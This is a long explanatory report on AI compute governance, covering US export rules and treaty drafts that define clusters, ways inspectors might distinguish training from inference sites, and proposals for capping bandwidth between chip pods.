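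By late July, the government had signaled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### January 2026: a figure to report

Since January 2026, US officials have decided case by case whether to license some exports of more powerful chips to China. Previously, they presumed they would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

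The rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H800, but its NVLink bandwidth is 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's. The H200 would have exceeded both limits in the 2022 test, but it can now qualify for a license.

Fast links alone do not disqualify a chip, but exporters still have to state its interconnect bandwidth in their applications. The figure covers both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except connections to other chips in the same package. An independent US laboratory then tests samples from each shipment to confirm that the bandwidth is no higher than the exporter stated.

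The definitions leave a possible gap. If a chip reaches some of its memory over an interconnect, the exporter can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which has no maximum, instead of memory bandwidth, which must stay below 6,500 GB/s. A designer might use this to stay under the limit, but officials would see the interconnect figure and could refuse the license.

The exporter must also show that sales to China do not delay US orders. For each product, the total processing performance shipped to China and Macau can be at most half of what US customers have received.

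### Which chips count as one cluster?

Some laws set thresholds for the most capable models by total training compute, regardless of how the developer connected the chips. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in California's SB 53. A rule for clusters, however, must define which chips count as part of the same cluster.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The requirement covered machines in one data center that were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if machine A has such a link to machine B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100s. Meta's Llama 3 cluster, with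 24,000 GPUs, would have been too small to report.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed requiring companies with such clusters to report regularly. It kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the networking threshold to more than 300 Gb/s. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposal.

Network speed would have been a poor way to tell training from inference under either text. An inference site with no backend network can have 400 Gb/s ports on its frontend, so it could have counted as a cluster if it was large enough. OpenAI and Microsoft's eight-plane training network uses links of exactly 100 Gb/s. The order did not specify whether its threshold applied to each link or to a machine's total bandwidth. If it applied to each link, that network would not have exceeded it.

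The order also left out clusters spread over several data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster more broadly, as any amount of compute that "can be viewed as a single system", even if its parts are far apart. The paper also lists physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as a possible way to enforce caps on compute.

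Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, use several tests in their treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Chips form one cluster if any of these conditions applies:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 Gb/s.
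- Their operator has networked them to perform workloads together.

The draft would require monitoring of clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computation that would take 16 H100s about five years at 40% utilization. The low monitoring threshold is meant to keep any unmonitored cluster too small for a banned run.

The monitoring would therefore cover many inference systems too. Meta's 16-GPU replica of Llama 3.1 405B is exactly at the threshold. A server with eight B300s, the minimum for Kimi K3, would exceed the threshold because it has the computing speed of about 20 H100s.

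The third condition matters for low-communication training. Google trained a model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, so such sites might not count as one cluster under the 25 Gb/s condition alone. They would under the third condition, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing together, which they could not determine from link speed.

### November 2026: linked data centers

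The newest US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also defines links by their purpose and sets no minimum speed. It took effect on November 19 and covers data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives these companies a combined processing score of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100 or 330 GB200 chips would reach that score. The limit also applies to the total across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

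| Text | What makes machines one cluster | Threshold in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | One data center and links of more than 100 Gb/s | About 50,000 |
| Commerce proposal (2024, never final) | Links of more than 300 Gb/s | About 50,000 |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Same place, more than 25 Gb/s between servers, or joint workloads | 16 |
| US export rule (November 2026) | One data center, or several that work as a unified whole | About 760, counting only compute for the listed companies |

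In 100 days at 40% utilization, 760 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The bureau wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on US chips. But the license requirement also covers inference, except for commercial recommender systems such as those of online retailers.

The definition of linked data centers can cover training over slow connections, which a bandwidth threshold could miss. It can also cover ordinary inference, because two sites that share user requests and copies of data might count as linked even if their chips never exchange activations or gradients. Sites without such links count separately, so an operator could stay below the rule's threshold by not linking its sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule would add them together, and to consider serving the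 listed companies on separate hardware.

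## Can an inspector tell a training site from an inference site?

The newest US export rule and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues both depend partly on what linked chips do together, so someone has to determine how the chips are being used. An inspector can often show that a site is badly equipped for a large training run, but it is much harder to show that a well-equipped site is only serving users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors who find a data center may still know little about how its operator uses it.

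### Signs ranked by access

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whose cooperation they require. A government can study satellite images, energy use, customs data and large payments without permission from the country it suspects. Inspections need that country's consent, and reports from the chips themselves need rules for chip makers. The table sorts signs of a site's purpose in a similar way, starting with those that need the least access.

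| Access needed | Sign | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite images, permits, power supply | The size of the site and when it opened |
| Records from sellers, customs or banks | Purchases of chips, switches and optics | How large a linked cluster the buyer could build |
| Help from a cloud provider | Rented hardware, power use, traffic between servers | Who uses how many chips, and often for what |
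| A meter on the site's power supply | Swings in power draw | Whether many chips work in step |
| A visit | Ports and cabling | Which chips can exchange data quickly |
| Continuous access to the switches | Traffic counts | Which chips actually exchange data |
| Access to every chip | Software counters or supply current | What kind of work each chip does |

### What outsiders can see

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers recognize AI data centers from above by their combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then its computing speed from that power, as they did for Horinger. For a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80%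 of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The method doesn't work everywhere. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

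Power is only a rough guide even to computing speed. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but Colossus 2 had 36% more computing speed at the time. An inspector can't tell from power or computing speed whether a site is used for training or inference, and the contracts that determine who uses a site are often secret.

### A site without a backend

A training run of GPT-6 Astra's size would need 121,000 GB200 chips, which fill 1,680 racks. A site with those racks but no backend network between them would look much like a training site with the same chips when seen from above.

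Suppose the operator tries to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B with one replica in each rack. Meta's batch of 16.8 million tokens gives each rack 10,000 tokens per step, which take about 0.38 seconds to process at 40% utilization. Each GPU then has to send about 22.5 GB to combine the gradients. With a backend of 100 GB/s per GPU, this takes 0.23 seconds. If the racks have only a frontend, with one 100 Gb/s port for every four GPUs, it takes 7.2 seconds:

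share of time spent computing = 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 7.2) ≈ 5%

Ports four times as fast would raise this to 17%, if the rest of the frontend could keep up, so an inspector who finds no backend still has to check the frontend's speed. Low-communication training would reduce the waiting, but the experiments described earlier used at most 64 replicas, far fewer than 1,680.

A site without a backend could also hold many small training runs, though it is a poor place for one very large run. In 100 days, a single rack could do about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training, slightly more than Covenant-72B took.

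### A site with a backend

The presence of a backend network is much weaker evidence of training than its absence is evidence of inference. Large groups of chips that serve a model together can span many servers, and operators like Microsoft want to move chips between different kinds of work. Researchers also need fast links for experiments much smaller than a frontier training run.

The number of chips the network joins is more informative. A few hundred chips are enough for most serving groups, so an operator who only serves models has little reason to pay for full bandwidth between tens of thousands of them.

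Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, shows how much an inspector could learn from each sign. Epoch AI estimated its power supply from six sources, including the substations, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The site has more than enough computing speed for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size, but that doesn't show that its chips work together.

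Purchase records could narrow this down. If all the chips were Blackwell GPUs, the site's 1,019,000 H100-equivalents would be about 408,000 chips. The table shows how many switches those chips would need in three of the designs described earlier.

| Backend for 408,000 GPUs | Switches | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| None, with each rack working alone | 0 | Serving from single racks |
| Separate islands of 512 GPUs | About 6,400 | Serving large models, small training runs |
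| Eight-plane networks of up to 131,072 GPUs each | About 19,000 | Large training runs, or any other use |

A large buyer may order switches for several sites at once, so the records alone might not show where the switches went. On a visit, an inspector could check whether the bottom switches have cables going up to a second tier. In the island design, they have none. But the inspector would see only how the cables run on that day.

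If the inspector finds the full network, they can distinguish training from serving only by how it is used. Total traffic is a poor guide, since the DeepSeek service on 96 H100s could send far more per GPU than Meta's Llama run did. Where the traffic goes is more useful, because gradients have to reach every replica at each exchange, whereas most serving traffic stays within one group. Inspectors would therefore need traffic counts for each pair of switches or servers.

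### Cloud providers as observers

At a site like Abilene, the company that runs the hardware already has some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers check whether their customers follow AI rules. Providers record which hardware each customer rents and for how long so they can bill for it. They also measure power use and traffic between servers to keep their systems working, and some record how busy each chip is. Providers usually cannot see a customer's code or data.

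Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to have four recognizable features:

- tens of thousands of accelerators on a high-bandwidth network
- fairly constant use of their computing power
- regular patterns of traffic between and within servers
- little traffic to or from the internet

A provider would ask customers what they plan to run, compare their answers with an automatic classification, and investigate unclear cases.

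Outside traffic, the last feature, is easy to misjudge because text takes up so little space. If the 121,000 chips in the earlier example each generated 2,800 tokens per second, the rate of the DeepSeek service on H100s, their output would total only about 11 Gb/s, which one fast network port could carry. A provider would have to measure the traffic, since the site's fiber capacity is a poor guide to it. A developer can also run inference all day to produce synthetic data or answers for reinforcement learning without serving outside users, so a lack of outside traffic doesn't prove that a site is used for training.

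By 2024, classification had worked well in laboratories, where one classifier distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that such results may not carry over to commercial data centers, because the laboratory researchers used few hardware setups and mostly ran their own jobs, which were more uniform than those of real customers. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 harmless jobs would wrongly flag about 50.

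The approach also depends on the provider being independent of the developer. Many developers, including SpaceXAI, run their own data centers, so they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in such cases.

### Swings in a site's power draw

An inspector who can't rely on the operator could put a meter on the site's power supply. In training, all the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange gradients, and they do this in step, so the swings in their power draw add up. In inference, the power draw of independent serving replicas rises and falls at different times, so the swings partly cancel out.

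Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether power readings can reveal training in simulated data centers. In their model, power draw during training swings about once per second, falling by roughly 30% during communication. Slow or overheated chips make this rhythm drift. A test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training runs without drift but only 59% of those with a small amount. A method also used in sonar, which follows the rhythm as it drifts, detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The meter needs to take at least two readings per second.

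These results allow false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows, or about three a day at a site that only serves models. A test that combined the windows raised far fewer, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

Real sites may be harder to classify than simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues could not check their simulation against facility-scale power measurements, which are proprietary, and they had to devise the inference part themselves. When groups of chips only do prefill, or process large batches of text offline, their power use can rise and fall much as it does in training. Equipment that smooths the load for the electricity grid can also flatten the swings, in which case the meter has to be between that equipment and the chips.

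The tracker searched for 0.3 to 1.7 swings per second, but a step in Meta's Llama run took about 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 swings per second. Inspectors would also have to search a wider range to find a cycle that slow.

A site's total energy use tells an inspector less than how its power draw changes over time, because the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on A100s. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the chip's maximum throughput in the declared number format. If the inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to as little as 5.9%.

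### Signals from single chips

The most accurate results come from measurements on the chips themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA's software already provides, including power, temperature and memory use, taken during training, inference and other work such as video rendering. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead measured current with a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, since it depends mainly on memory speed and briefly lowers the current.

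*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a current probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned to recognize only decode, prefill and an idle chip, and it flagged everything else.

| Experiment | Hardware | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs per machine | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 98.2% accuracy in detecting training |
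| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 recordings of five seconds, with 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 23.4 hours, with one model of 168 million parameters | At least 99.9% of windows with prohibited training flagged |

Accuracy generally falls when operators disguise their work.

The software readings are easy to collect, but inspectors can trust them only if the operator can't change them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that today's GPUs have no trustworthy built-in record of their use, and that the host computer can reset or forge the counters. They tested having an outside computer send the GPU a calculation and time the answer. A late answer can mean that the GPU is busy with something else, though not necessarily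 training. A probe that measures electric current avoids the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard it at the GPU.

Kimpson's method also depends on honest recordings of all the permitted work. When the recordings left out prefill, the detector flagged every window of prefill. Using a short recording from one day, it flagged 29% of ordinary decode on other days. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare, which may not be training.

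### From eight GPUs to a data center

The largest machine in the three chip experiments had eight GPUs. None covered a full rack, a mixture-of-experts model spread over many servers, or a commercial service that runs many models under changing demand. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, training was easier to recognize on several GPUs than on one. That is encouraging for larger clusters, but it doesn't show how often a busy serving site would cause false alarms.

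Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, probes on 121,000 chips would raise nearly 14,000 false alarms per hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a real training run should set off alarms on thousands of connected chips at once, but the experiments did not test this.

The chip-level tests also count fine-tuning as training, although a law may allow fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be generating answers, so their signals could look like ordinary inference. An inspector would still need to check the cabling or the traffic counts to judge the size of a run, since these can show whether a flagged chip is working with seven others or with 100,000.

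## Could a bandwidth cap allow inference and prevent large training runs?

A bandwidth cap is one way to make large training runs impractical at a site, which would leave inspectors less to work out. Chips keep their fast links within a small group, called a pod, but the pod has only a very slow connection to everything outside it. Users' prompts and answers fit through this connection because text takes up little space, but sending a large model's gradients could take weeks.

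The cap has to cover both the frontend and backend networks. In the earlier example of a site without a backend, the racks could still exchange gradients over their frontend, spending about 5% of their time computing.

### From fixed sets to retrofitted limits

Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set", a small group of chips that the manufacturer ties together and that can't easily be networked with others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes both this version and a looser one, which uses an adjustable cap to limit how many chips can be connected or how much bandwidth they share. Both versions need new hardware or firmware. Rahman notes that no current chip has a fixed-set mechanism and that many chips already in use can't have one added.

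*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the limit in the network equipment rather than the chips, so that it would also work for existing chips. Each pod would connect to the outside through a device with a physical switch that sets its speed to either a normal rate, such as 400 Gb/s, or about 1 Mb/s. Inspectors would check the switch on random visits and watch it with cameras in between. They would also have to check that the device had not been altered before delivery and that the pod had no other way to communicate, such as radio.

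The inspectors would not need to see the operator's code, weights or data, which is the main attraction of the method. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high and estimate that it would take less than two years to develop.

Retrofitted limits are easy to change. Governments could relax them if large training runs became safe, or set different limits for different sites. But a country that left the agreement could also restore its fast network quickly. Limits built into the chips would last longer.

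### The gap between gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart calculate an example cap from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B. Each replica in Meta's training run had 128 H100s, so they use pods of that size. At every step, a pod has to send its own gradient and receive the combined one:

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

This is a minimum that assumes a central server adds up the gradients. With a ring all-reduce, each pod would send almost twice as much.

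For inference, only tokens have to enter and leave the pod. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta's replicas of 16 GPUs read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which would be 40,000 for 128 GPUs:

40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s

Generating text is slower and takes only about 17 KB/s. Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as prompts.

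Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000. Training would then need 13.1 MB/s, still about 150 times as much as inference.

| Traffic of a pod of 128 H100s, each way | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB/s |
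| **Example cap (1 Mb/s)** | **125 KB/s** |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Generating text | 17 KB/s |

The cap of 1 Mb/s is somewhat higher than the inference traffic, but it would make even the low-communication training run take about 100 times as long. Ordinary training would be impractical because a single exchange of gradients would take 75 days, about as long as Meta's whole run.

Scher and Thiergart also check pipeline parallelism, where pods exchange activations instead of gradients. The gap is smaller because one row of Llama's activations is only about 15,000 times as large as a token. For a model with narrower rows of 5,000 numbers, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised this rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

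The same cap would make loading a model very slow. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B also take up 810 GB, so a pod would need 75 days to load them before it could serve any users. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest switching to the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, loading the weights takes about 16 seconds.

### A test with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working version of the idea in July (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026). They used two servers with two A100s each, connected by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. A small program on each server recorded how much data the server sent and received, and raised an alert if the traffic was too high.

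| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training of Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Text generation with Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |

The alert threshold was 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s), eight times the cap in Scher and Thiergart's example. Ordinary and low-communication training both exceeded it by a wide margin. The low-communication run exchanged data between servers only once every 500 steps and sent about 100 GB in total, compared with over 10 TB for ordinary training, but its bursts still set off the alert.

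A hard limit of 1 MB/s would be more restrictive than an alert, because sending the 10 TB of the ordinary run would take about 116 days at that speed.

Image generation came closest to the 1 MB/s limit, at 700 KB/s. The test produced one image every two seconds, so a service twice as fast would probably have exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also used a second alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, which 700 KB/s would trigger if it continued for the whole hour. Video generation caused less traffic because each video takes much longer to compute. The results suggest that images and video need far less bandwidth than training, but operators of these services would need higher limits than those who only generate text.

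Loading a model exceeded the limit here too. Besides allowing rare exceptions, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending new weights through a server that the inspectors trust. The server would check that the operator is allowed to use those weights before passing them on.

The test has several limitations, most of which they point out themselves:

- Production systems use dozens of GPUs or more for one model, with much faster links inside each server.
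- The software ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could have changed the readings.
- The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not cover every connection.
- The low-communication run used one basic method and made no serious attempt to stay under the limit.
- The test did not cover reinforcement learning, adapters, or the many small experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time.

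It therefore shows that a limit is easy to set up and that ordinary training is easy to recognize, but it provides little evidence about an operator determined to cheat.

### Prototypes in hardware

A limiter on separate hardware would be harder to tamper with than a program on the operator's server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of a single tray. It uses data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't give the prototype's speed or say how well it resists tampering.

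Amodo is also working on a more intrusive method. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. A second computer repeats some of the declared work and compares the results with the copied traffic. The comparison can reveal what the chips computed, while a bandwidth cap only limits how much data they exchange. But the second computer has to process the operator's data, so both sides need to trust the arrangement.

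Operators could also be required to erase a pod's memory at regular intervals. This would remove any training progress stored there, and the cap would prevent the operator from quickly copying it elsewhere first. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey of Amodo explains how an inspector could confirm that the memory has been erased. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a key that the inspector provides. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time for the machine to recalculate them.

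Based on tests with H200 hardware, Amodo estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without its disks. With 15 TB of disk storage included, it could take more than 24 hours. An operator could accept losing 43 minutes every few days, but not a full day. Storing the disks outside the pod would avoid most of the delay.

None of these methods has had much testing against skilled opponents. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that should help. Lucid, a startup that develops verification technology, is fitting H100 servers with monitoring devices, partly to detect traffic above an approved limit. According to Amodo, a government-funded team will attack the system and publish the results, including failures.

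### Faster inference needs a higher cap

Scher and Thiergart based their cap on Meta's inference speeds from 2024, and newer systems produce far more tokens. The DeepSeek service on 96 H100s generated about 2,800 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, a pod of 128 H100s would send 760 KB/s, six times the cap.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 on current hardware. A rack of 72 such GPUs would need about 1.4 MB/s, which is above even their own limit. Training a model of that size takes about 134 GB/s in each direction if a step lasts 10 seconds, or 13.4 MB/s with Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction. That is only about nine times the inference traffic, so a cap just high enough for inference would slow training about 9-fold, well short of the intended 100-fold.

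Compressing the text would widen the gap again. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could take less than one bit each, compared with the 16 bits in this estimate. At one bit per token, the rack would need only 90 KB/s.

Average traffic is also much lower than the maximum. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a limit of about 100 KB/s per rack. It puts Google's computing power in late 2025 at the equivalent of about 3 million H100s and its traffic at 480 trillion tokens a month. That comes to about 6,200 tokens per second for a rack with the power of 100 H100s, or 12 KB/s at two bytes per token. But Google announced that token figure in May 2025, and by October it reported about 1.3 quadrillion a month, which would raise the average to about 33 KB/s. The average is also taken over chips that Google used for other work, and a cap has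 to allow for the busiest racks.

Users would notice a tight cap even if the average traffic fits within it. A 128,000-token prompt is 272 KB, so it would take 2.2 seconds to enter the pod at 1 Mb/s. On DeepSeek's Ascend chips, half of the answers to prompts averaging 98,000 tokens start within 277 milliseconds. At 8 Mb/s, the 128,000-token prompt would take about that long just to arrive.

The limit therefore has to depend on the model, the hardware and the service. Both proposals allow for this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would start from a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s and let operators negotiate a higher limit if they can show they need it. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for each direction, since a pod that generates long answers needs little bandwidth for its output.

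### Does a serving system fit into one pod?

Everything that exchanges activations or KV caches has to be in the same pod. If DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread over two pods, each token produces at least 1.2 MB of traffic between them, even if each layer sends only one copy of the token's activation vector to the other pod. At 1 Mb/s, the two pods together could process one token every 10 seconds.

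Prefill and decode also have to share a pod, because the cap makes sending caches between pods impractical. The table shows how long it would take to send the cache for a 128,000-token prompt.

| Model | Cache | Time at 1 Mb/s | Time at 8 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 GB | 6 days | 18 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.0 GB | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.11 GB | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

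Even the smallest cache would take too long to send between pods under such a cap. When a user continues a conversation, the operator would have to send the request to the pod that holds the cache or let another pod recompute the cache from the text. Moonshot's design, which runs prefill and decode in separate clusters, would not work.

Several current systems would fit into a pod of 128 chips. The smallest setup that DeepSeek calls efficient for V4.1-Flash uses 128 GPUs, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode. DaoCloud served GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs. DeepSeek's 2025 service would be too large, since one prefill group and one decode group had 176 GPUs in total. But a smaller decode group would lose little efficiency, because most of the benefit of spreading out the experts comes with the first 64 chips.

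SRAM-based chips don't fit this scheme. Groq used 576 of its first chips for a model with 70 billion parameters, so the model would have to span at least five pods of 128 chips. Each token's activations take up 16 kilobytes, so a 1 Mb/s cap between pods would limit the whole system to about eight tokens per second. The 576 chips together have less memory than two H100s, so a larger pod of them would pose little risk. A rule could define pods by memory and computing speed instead of the number of chips.

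### Larger pods can train larger models

Pods may soon grow for ordinary commercial reasons. Madhavan and colleagues explain that electrical links limit a scale-up group to about one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs. A chip's connections must fit along its edge, and its memory links already take up much of that space. Optical links can use more of the chip's area, which would allow groups of more than 1,152 GPUs.

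The cap does not prevent training inside a pod, so larger pods would weaken it. The table assumes 100 days of training on GB200 chips at 40% utilization.

| Chips in the pod | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 72 | 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 128 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,152 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a pod of 128 GB200s could reach that in 100 days. Enforcing such a low threshold would require smaller pods or inspections of what happens inside them. A bandwidth cap is better suited to preventing runs like GPT-6 Astra's, which would take one such pod about 260 years.

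### The objection from distributed training

The main objection to a cap is that low-communication training keeps improving. Scher and Thiergart call their 10,000-fold reduction rough, but it is much larger than what large runs have achieved so far. Covenant-72B reduced its traffic about 2,200-fold compared with exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step, and Google's 4-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo reduced the required bandwidth about 240-fold.

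The number of pods is another obstacle. A 100-day run of GPT-6 Astra's size would need 121,000 chips, or about 950 pods of 128, whereas the largest DiLoCo experiment described earlier used 64 replicas.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that bandwidth limits would make covert training of a new frontier model at least 350 times less efficient, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. An operator would need that many times the GPUs or the time. The estimate is for a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size Lucid assumes for current frontier models. Smaller models have smaller gradients, so a cap would slow their training less. Lucid develops this technology, so it has an interest in its success.

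Scher and Thiergart doubt that better methods will ever fully close the gap between the bandwidth needed to exchange gradients in training and the bandwidth needed to send tokens in inference, but they expect governments would have to adjust the limits over time. A cap would also do little to slow reinforcement learning or adapter training, which depend much less on exchanging large gradients.

### What else would be needed

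A pod cap also works only at sites that inspectors know about and can visit. Rahman finds that at other sites, cluster-size thresholds and internet bandwidth limits are not enough on their own to prevent large training runs. Rahman recommends four other measures and rates how well each would work against states and against companies and other private groups.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
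|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands or goes out of use. Future chips could confirm their location by answering signals from several servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer limits how far it can be from each server. A registry would also make the bandwidth cap more useful, because inspectors could compare the number of chips they find in capped pods with the number the operator owns. The registry would be weakened by the large number of existing chips that can't report their location.

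**Whistleblower programs** work with any hardware. A large secret project needs many people to buy, install and maintain its chips, and any of them could report it. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Such programs work less well against states, because a government can prevent its employees from contacting a foreign authority.

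**A memory threshold** would require operators to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues counts only computing speed, but memory limits the size of the model a site can train. Rahman estimates that the threshold would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. The threshold would exempt a server with eight H100s but not one with eight B300s, which the draft already covers.

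**Challenge inspections** are short-notice visits to sites where inspectors suspect a violation. They have a precedent in arms control, where the United States and Russia have inspected each other's nuclear sites. Rahman adds that governments can look for unusual purchases, because a secret run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would need hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Rahman rates none of the four measures as highly effective against states, and expects them to work only when combined with each other and with ordinary intelligence work. Amodo also recommends combining technical checks with whistleblowers, audits and intelligence.
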